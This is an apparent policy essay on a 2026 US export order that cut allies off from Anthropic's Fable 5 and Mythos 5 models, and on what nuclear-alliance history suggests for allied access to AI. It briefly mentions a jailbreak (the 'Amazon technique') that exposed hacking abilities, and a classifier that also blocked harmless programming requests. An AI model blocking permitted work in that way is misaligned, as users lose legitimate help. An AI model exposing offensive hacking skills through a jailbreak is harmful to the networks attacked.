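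Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they lived, as well as companies incorporated abroad. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, and Rozenshtein notes that some might have been needed to fix the problem. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so that night it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and announced this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

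Officials gave more than one reason for the order. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own security (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Lutnick wrote in the letter of the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

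Neither reason required treating Britain like China. The order would have let Americans keep using the models if Anthropic had been able to identify them, even though Chinese or Russian users could hide behind American accounts. That weakens the best argument for a worldwide ban, which is that those users could also hide behind accounts in friendly countries.

Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order kept allies from using Fable 5 without keeping this ability from China. The officials' alarm makes more sense if they feared that more jailbreaks would follow, because a broad one would have exposed hacking skills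 that only Mythos had.

### A legal basis that nobody had tested

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once and need no public notice. The department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, so it is a strange basis for a ban on Canadians. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

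Even if those provisions applied, it was doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The argument depends on a few steps:

- Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.
- The clearest case of a release is handing over source code or a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy.
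- A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights.
- The department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could answer that a rival might extract some of the technology through distillation, which means training its own model on many of Fable 5's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the same rules exempt finished software from the provision on foreigners inside the United States, even though a determined engineer can often work backwards from the software to its source code. Rozenshtein finds the government's case at least plausible, since a model's answers might themselves contain controlled information. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did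 not cover it.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, with the question still open.

Allies had little chance to object before the order took effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A review by other agencies could have let the State Department raise concerns about how the order would affect allies.

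### What happened to Britain and the EU agency

Britain was not exempt from the ban despite its decades of nuclear and intelligence cooperation with the United States, and Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore access. A source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of that, according to The Next Web's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026). American officials indicated that if they relaxed the ban at all, they would more likely relax it for everyone (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* carries the same report).

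The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met that Monday at Evian in France. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked to Lutnick about a scheme for "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* attributes this to diplomats who described the talks as unfinished. A White House official said only that the administration had open communication with its allies.

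Some early users kept their access. The order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, which Constantin reports the American companies Dragos and Cisco could still use. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Officials and executives quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) said the Pentagon and other American agencies also kept using Anthropic's most advanced models. At the same time, Defence secretary Pete Hegseth was celebrating having expelled the company from the Pentagon.

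### Who got access back, and on what terms

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American, including government agencies. Their foreign employees could also use the model, so a French engineer at a listed company could work with Mythos 5 while the French government could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 remained blocked.

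OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced the same day that it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that OpenAI did so at the government's request. An ally that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would still have faced limits sought by the American government.

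Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- detect and address security risks on its own initiative;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company falls short of its commitments (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic made all three commitments to the American government, and none gives an ally any right to notice, consultation or continued service.

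Fable 5 returned for users everywhere on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests than before and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. International members of Glasswing had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. The European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos on 1 July, but it had a cybersecurity version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

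The ban was probably short partly because it hurt Americans. Anthropic had to cut off its domestic customers, more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the curbs, and a long ban might have damaged confidence in the whole American industry. A future ban could hurt Americans less. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and which of their systems call the restricted models. If AI companies can do the same for their own customers, a future government could block foreigners without cutting off Americans, and fewer people in Washington would demand that it stop.

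Later events gave allies little more certainty. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. It then emerged that the White House wanted an American review before the British tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, "because they're American companies", as quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). In October the administration dropped its objection, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had informally lost and then informally regained the chance to test models before release, which is narrower than a right to use them afterwards.

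### What governments said and what they paid for

On 14 June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong" if countries did not learn from the episode and diversify (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)). Some European lawmakers also wanted to depend less on American models. They talked of a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI. Starmer and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, instead asked for better access to American models. Modi used the Evian summit to call for "broad and inclusive" access, DW reported.

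None of these statements committed money. Governments had already announced large sums for sovereign AI, meaning models or computing facilities that a state controls itself, but these plans came before the order and so can't be a response to it:

- Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for AI computing.
- India's cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees for its national AI programme in March 2024.
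- Japan announced a plan in late 2024 for more than 10 trillion yen of public support for chips and AI by 2030.
- President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI in February 2025, most of it private and much of it foreign.
- Britain promised up to £500 million for a sovereign AI unit in June 2025.
- South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build domestic models with state support.

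Germany's best-known project is a private data centre that Deutsche Telekom built with the American chip company Nvidia for about €1 billion.

These figures mix budgets, ceilings and investors' promises, so their total would mean little. They do show that allied governments saw the risk of dependence well before June 2026. Dependence is also hard to escape, as the German example shows. A data centre in Munich running a European model protects its users from an order like Lutnick's, but it still needs American chips, and the department has used the same kind of letter to stop chip sales.

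In late June, while Fable 5 was still blocked, several European governments and the EU moved closer to the United States by joining Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. A. J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios, in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, work with American companies where they could and "build around what we can't". His company sells an alternative to American models, so he had reason to stress the last part, but his summary fits what the Europeans were doing.

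### What allies could fall back on

How much a ban hurts an ally depends on how much better the lost model is than the best one the ally can still use. For most users in June, the difference was modest. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remained available, and companies could switch their software to them, though Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need to check contracts and data rules first. Cyber defenders who relied on Mythos lost more. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Kimi K2.7's success on the Amazon tasks is consistent with this, because Anthropic's small models could do those tasks too.

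Older American models are therefore a good fallback if an order targets one new model, but not if the ban is broader. Domestic models are a safer fallback, though they are less capable. Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France build their own models, but the strongest public models in December 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The strongest fallback that no American official can switch off is a Chinese open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the leading American models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. A month later, the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

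A lag of some months is tolerable for office work or programming. It matters more in cybersecurity, where an attacker with a newer model may find a flaw before the defender does. Moonshot also removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. That is still far above its predecessor's 33 percent, but an ally replacing Mythos would get a model whose developer had deliberately weakened the skill the ally needed. An allied government would also have to decide whether to trust a Chinese model with its security, even if it ran the model on its own computers.

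### Promoting exports while restricting them

In July 2025 Trump had signed an order on *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. It told the Commerce Department to help groups of American companies sell complete packages abroad, from chips and data systems to models and applications. One stated purpose was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, but the department's June 2026 order gave those countries a reason to consider Chinese models.

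The two policies can be compatible, since a government may want to sell most of its technology and hold back the most dangerous part. Buyers could plan around that if they knew where the line was, but in June 2026 they learned it from a letter to one company. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes repeated reversals on the issue. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that outsiders are also unsure how to qualify for the later "trusted partner" programme for companies.

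In November the United States and nine other countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's purpose as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Signing may make American officials more willing to trust these countries with powerful models, since Lutnick cited diversion as the danger in June. But a commitment to guard the technology does not itself give them a right to use it.

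On 16 October, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick's order, by contrast, mainly affected remote use, because nearly everyone abroad reached Fable 5 that way.

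The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry has said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. An ally that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can therefore keep running it, and Beijing would have no practical way to take it back even without the exemption. The exemption does not require Moonshot to publish the weights of its next model. If Moonshot stops publishing weights, the ally's copy will keep working but fall further behind frontier models.

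## What the nuclear cases imply for offers of AI access

The allies that lost Fable 5 in June 2026 had only shared access, which gave them no right to a warning or to continued service. Researchers have proposed firmer arrangements. Some would amount to protected access, in which a leading state guarantees that an ally can use its advanced AI, or will be defended by it, but keeps control of the models. Others would give allies part-ownership of a model or a copy of their own. Each resembles one of the forms of nuclear protection, at least in who can cut the ally off.

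| Nuclear arrangement | AI counterpart | Who can cut the ally off | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to retaliate | Promise to defend the ally's networks with the patron's AI | The patron's government | At once, by doing nothing |
| Warheads on allied soil under the patron's sole control | Use of a model on the provider's servers | The provider or its government | Within hours |
| Dual-key weapons | A model in a data centre on the ally's soil, under joint control | Either partner | Within hours if the chips need a remote licence; otherwise only updates stop |
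| Multilateral Force | A jointly owned project | The state that hosts the computers, or the suppliers of chips | At once for the host, over months or years for suppliers |
| Polaris missiles | Model weights handed over for national use | Nobody can switch off the copy, but the patron can withhold newer ones | The copy falls behind within months |

An ally gets much more from a model on the provider's servers than from a warhead it may not touch, because its people work with the model every day. But the provider alone still controls it, as with the warhead. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline the same evening and that they stayed offline for 18 days. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries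 (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

An ally with an American model in its own data centre could veto the model's use, just as the holder of a second key could veto the use of a nuclear weapon. That is little help to a country that wants to keep the model on. But if the data centre also served the AI company's other customers, the ally could cost the company money by switching it off. This would give the ally some protection against abandonment, which a second key to a nuclear weapon never did.

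Giving an ally a model's weights would make it about as independent as Polaris made Britain. The United States could not stop the ally from running its copy. But Britain's missiles would have taken years to decay without American parts, while a model can fall behind newer models in a few months.

### Proposals led by the United States

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a bargain loosely modelled on the NPT. Its members would make three commitments:

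- regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes;
- share the benefits, especially with states that would otherwise get few of them;
- stop non-members from undercutting the other two commitments, for example through export controls on chips.

The benefits could include subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, help adapting models to local needs, or cash. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing both chips and models.

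O'Keefe warns that a state must not be able to leave the agreement and keep the shared chips and weights. India's use of a Canadian reactor for its 1974 explosion shows why this matters. But if a state loses the benefit when it breaks the rules, a patron that changes its mind can also take the benefit away from a state that has followed them. O'Keefe suggests procedures to limit unilateral action by powerful members, and without such procedures membership would not have helped anyone in June.

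Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies train frontier models together. His precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies in three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and how early it got the aircraft. The AI project's computers would be in the United States, under American guard. The American government would consult the other participants but make the decisions, and the others could leave if they disliked the results.

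Allies could use the finished model over the internet, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would run the model under monitoring. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to power stations. The choice matters a great deal to allies because another order like the one in June could cut off access to the model over the internet in an evening, while a licensed copy might keep running.

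Belfield compares three kinds of project and ranks this one above a purely private and a purely American one on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The right to leave is also weaker than it sounds, because an ally that had paid for part of a data centre in Texas would have to leave that part behind.

Special chips might address both O'Keefe's worry and the ally's. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a processor attached to each AI chip that could prove how the chip was used or block forbidden uses. A leading state could send a model to an ally's chips, where the ally could run it in private and the sender could not take it back. The chips would stop the ally from copying the weights or removing the safeguards.

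No nuclear patron could offer a comparable guarantee, because it would have lost control of any warhead that an ally could fire freely. But the AI guarantee depends on a chip design that every government trusts and on close supervision of the factories. Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need to crack only one device to extract a model. Even an irrevocable copy of this year's model would not entitle an ally to next year's.

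### Trading data centres and chip supplies for access

Other writers start from what allies have to sell. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, proposes that they offer "compute for access". They would build data centres, which American AI companies badly need, and get guaranteed use of the best models in return. He wants these deals to guard against three dangers:

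- The supplier raises prices or sells an inferior version. An ally can protect itself by keeping its systems able to switch between models.
- The supplier cuts back service because computing power is scarce. Buying from several suppliers in different countries helps.
- The supplier cuts the ally off. No ally can fully avoid this, but it can run its most sensitive work on secure domestic computers and keep a less advanced developer, such as Mistral, in business as a fallback.

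Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with a podcast, that allies should get access at least as good as the American commercial market gets (*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*). This would have helped allies little in June, when Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for Americans too. In the same interview, he advises allies to sign with companies rather than with Washington, because companies with billions invested abroad would lobby against a cut-off. That is plausible, but no contract would have let Anthropic ignore the order while it lobbied.

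Forethought, a research organisation, thinks other democracies should bargain harder for access. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and fears that these democracies will then lose nearly all their influence. It recommends that they build data centres, buy shares in AI companies and support American foreign policy. If the United States still refused them access, Forethought thinks they should be ready to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Japan did get a better treaty in 1960, when American officials worried that it might become neutral, but it never had to threaten to supply the other side.

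Forethought also suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. In theory this would enforce the deal, but an ally would have to threaten to attack the country that defends it. As a last resort, Forethought suggests building superintelligence so that it refuses to help crush other countries. It admits that making this binding would require the United States to hand political and military power permanently to AI.

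Allies have valuable things to withhold. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. *The Future's Not Set* describes Judith Dada's idea for a coalition that would use these machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy as leverage. Winter-Levy finds such leverage useful in almost every scenario, and most useful where AI advances fast and the best models stay far ahead.

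Several of these countries also depend on American troops, so even an ally with a strong position in the chip trade may have to give way. Belfield notes that if East Asian allies withheld chips, the United States could threaten to stop defending them against China. South Korea faced a similar imbalance in 1975, when the Americans never had to say outright that its security was at stake.

Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that tying Europe's industry to American AI companies will only deepen their hold over it. Kaltheuner argues that the case for getting frontier access at any cost ignores what Europe would lose if that case were wrong, including billions in spending and greater dependence on three American cloud companies. These objections are strongest if the ally pays for data centres that can run only one company's models, and weaker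 if it owns the building and the chips, because it could then run another model there.

### Building without the United States

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, reject the whole trade. They argue that countries such as France, Canada and Japan face a choice between depending on foreign models and being weak without them. They propose a joint project with a few main sites, shared costs and licences for every member. Appointed leaders would run it so that governments did not have to agree on every decision.

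Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), written just after the June order, puts the cost of a competitive project at $500 billion over four years. Leicht's figure is higher because it includes experiments, failed attempts, staff, the purchase of existing companies and about 3 million advanced chips, while the lower figures cover one training run and one cluster. Homi Bhabha's estimate for Indian bombs was low for much the same reason. Abecassis and colleagues say that their figures are not annual budgets, so a finance minister should look at Leicht's estimate instead.

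Chip supply is a harder limit than money. Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States in October 2025, and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. Nearly all the new chips would have to come from American companies, so the United States could stop the project before it was finished, much as it stopped the South Korean programme while the French plant was still on order.

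Leicht also doubts that the coalition would hold together. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, and that Britain, Japan and South Korea would rather keep their American deals. The Multilateral Force had the same weakness. Leicht would make members commit most of their money and equipment in a form they could not take back. Even so, he thinks the project probably won't happen.

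CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* describes a smaller project started by France, Germany and the European Commission, which plan an early 2026 launch for a non-profit laboratory focused on more reliable models.

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, borrow from nuclear hedging instead. They cite an estimate that building a fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take ten years. They recommend what they call AI latency, modelled on Japan's ability to build a bomb. European governments would use American models but keep the engineers, data and computers needed to adapt an open-weight model quickly, and practise switching between suppliers. They would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions, because otherwise they might still be arguing when they needed to act.

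### A comparison of three choices

A simple calculation shows when each choice makes sense. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that an ally gets 100 units of value a year from frontier models. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a cut-off, *L* the loss it would cause an unprepared ally, and *B* the yearly cost of building. Let *g* be the quality gap, meaning the share of the value that the ally loses when it uses its own model or an open-weight one instead. Keeping a fallback ready costs 2 units a year and reduces the loss from a cut-off to *g* × *L*. The expected yearly costs are:

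- Accept access: *p* × *L*
- Build alone: *B* + *g* × 100
- Accept and keep a fallback: 2 + *p* × *g* × *L*

| Case | *p* | *L* | *B* | *g* | Accept | Build alone | Accept with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60 | 30 | 20% | 6 | 50 | 3.2 |
| More reliable patron | 2% | 60 | 30 | 20% | 1.2 | 50 | 2.2 |
| Much larger loss | 10% | 600 | 30 | 20% | 60 | 50 | 14 |
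| Cheaper building | 10% | 60 | 10 | 20% | 6 | 30 | 3.2 |
| Wider quality gap | 10% | 60 | 30 | 80% | 6 | 110 | 6.8 |
| Unreliable patron, much larger loss | 50% | 600 | 30 | 20% | 300 | 50 | 62 |

At the starting values, a fallback is worth having once the yearly chance of a cut-off passes about 4 percent. Building alone does badly because the ally has to use the weaker model every day, not just during a cut-off. If the costs and quality gap stay at their starting values, building alone is better than having a fallback only if an unprepared ally would lose more than 240 units a year on average to cut-offs, over twice what the frontier models are worth to it.

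A fallback is worth little when the gap is wide, because a model that can do only a fifth of the job gives little protection against a cut-off. The case for joint building is strongest then. Suppose a coalition member pays a fifth of Leicht's $125 billion a year, or $25 billion, and the project reaches the frontier, leaving no gap. If the gap would otherwise be 80 percent, the yearly chance of a cut-off 20 percent and the loss $200 billion, accepting the offer would cost $40 billion a year, keeping a fallback $34 billion and joint building $25 billion.

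Nobody knows the real values. In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz estimates that a Chinese open-weight model was five to six months behind the best American ones in June. In The Recursive's *Back Europe's AI frontrunners and create a pull effect for everyone else*, Andreas Liebl puts European models about a year behind. How much such a delay matters depends on the work. The June cut-off alone is very little evidence of how likely another one is.

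The calculation also leaves out how the patron responds. In the nuclear cases, a state that built a bomb risked losing the patron's protection. Leicht expects the United States to answer a rival frontier project with tariffs, less intelligence sharing or a ban on chip sales, any of which would make building more expensive. A government that only stores an open-weight model is much less likely to provoke such a response.

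### Where AI differs from a nuclear umbrella

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. Several of these differences affect an ally's choice.

A nuclear umbrella can deter attack without being used, so an ally may go decades without learning whether the promise was good. Allies use AI every day and, as Leicht points out, can't stockpile it. A patron can therefore apply small amounts of pressure, such as slowing service or delaying a release. It loses much less by doing this than by abandoning an ally in a war, so allies should expect it more often. Cold War governments could not rehearse an American decision to risk New York to defend Hamburg, but an ally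 can rehearse losing AI access by running its ministries on the fallback for a day.

Grimm objects in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* that the United States has no more control over AI models than over the other American software Europeans use. He also expects future restrictions to be narrower than the one in June. This is reasonable for models that draft letters. But the American government has far more reason to restrict a model that can break into computer networks than to restrict a spreadsheet, and the most capable models can increasingly do both office work and hacking.

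A small nuclear arsenal can also be enough, while a lagging AI model may not be. Gallois did not think France had to match the Soviet arsenal to deter an attack, but much of AI's value depends on having a better model than competitors. Leicht notes that financial traders already pay heavily for an advantage of microseconds, though he concedes that a few months' lead in research may matter little when a product takes two years to reach the market. Allies therefore need frontier access for some work and can do without it for much of the rest.

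AI is also a poor fit for Olson and Zeckhauser's idea of a public good, because a chip processing a query from Denmark can't process one from Ohio at the same moment. When computing power is short, a provider has a reason to ration allies' access even if relations are excellent. Building data centres directly eases the shortage, so it is a better contribution to an AI alliance than a general promise of support.

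Allies that use foreign AI depend on both the company and its government, and either can cut them off alone. Lockheed built the Polaris missile but could not decide which countries got it, whereas an AI company can raise its prices, withdraw a model or leave a market without asking its government. However, AI companies also want foreign customers, which works in the allies' favour.

Open-weight models have no nuclear equivalent, because no government ever released a working bomb for other countries to copy for free. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model and weakest once the capability has spread. Limits from Washington that are too broad or unpredictable may push allies towards China or towards models of their own.

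It is uncertain how long this fallback will last. Leicht thought in June that open-weight models were about four months behind and expected the lag to grow as American companies hid more of their best work from imitators. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish models with dangerous abilities.

### Why the umbrella is the wrong precedent for rivals

West Germany, Japan and South Korea relied on an ally, not an adversary, so their choices are no evidence that China would accept dependence on American AI, or that the United States would accept dependence on Chinese AI. China's own history suggests it would not, since Mao did not trust even an ally's promise enough to forgo building a bomb.

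The better precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. In their account, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb.

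O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join his agreement. If it did, it would presumably want something it could check or enforce itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest mutual vetoes, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's computing power, so that the side that was behind could make the leader slow down or share. They also consider promises not to develop technology that would undermine another state's nuclear deterrent. These promises would be very hard to verify, and if an unforeseen threat appeared, the weaker side might already be too far behind to respond.

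Sharing with allies can also alarm rivals. Belfield expects it to reassure them, because many governments would find it harder than one to hide a surprise attack. But the Soviet Union objected to the Multilateral Force because it would have given West Germany a share. China might similarly care more about which governments got the results of an allied AI project than about how many supervised it.

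The distinction between ally and rival is not always clear. Leicht worries that a dominant America might one day demand an ally's land, resources or military bases. An ally that takes this risk seriously shares one of a rival's reasons for wanting its own models, however good the terms of access are.

### Which conditions of acceptance carry over

Allies judged the American promise to defend them partly by the presence of American soldiers who would share their danger. American data centres on allied soil could offer similar reassurance, since a company that had to abandon them would lose a large investment. But losing money is easier to accept than losing soldiers. A president who closes a foreign data centre loses some tax revenue and faces a dispute with the company, which may be able to move its work elsewhere. Data centres should reassure allies somewhat, but less than an infantry division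 did.

Japan's hedging applies better to AI, because an ally can do the equivalent more cheaply, as long as it doesn't make people use the fallback when better models are available. The most serious objection is Leicht's warning that governments supporting a weaker national AI company may start forcing their own ministries and firms to use it, and may put off securing anything better because they believe the company's optimistic progress reports.

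Fear of losing protection restrained West Germany and South Korea, and it could also deter an ally that relies on the United States for both troops and AI from building its own AI. But it is unclear whether the United States objects to allied AI as it objected to allied bombs. Axios reports that the Trump administration has criticised Europe for not having a strong AI industry. If the United States would not mind an ally building its own model, doing so is safer, but the ally could not win promises by hinting that it might build one, as Sato did by hinting at a bomb.

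The danger of preventive attack mostly does not apply to AI. A West German bomb might have provoked a war, but an ally that trains a large model is unlikely to be invaded. The danger could return if governments came to see an AI project as a route to military dominance, and Hatz describes proposals in which rival powers would sabotage each other's most advanced projects. For now, refusing to sell chips would stop most allied projects with much less risk than an attack.

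Having a say in the patron's decisions seems to have mattered little in the nuclear cases. It probably matters more for AI, because restrictions take effect in peacetime and affect allies immediately. NATO has had a nuclear planning group since the 1960s, but it had no agreed way to settle disputes over AI access when its July 2026 summit in Ankara began. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the argument to remain in informal talks. Even a right to a week's notice would have let most users move their work to an older model before they lost access to Fable 5. American officials could reply that if a model is dangerous enough to switch off, a week's notice gives attackers another week to use it.
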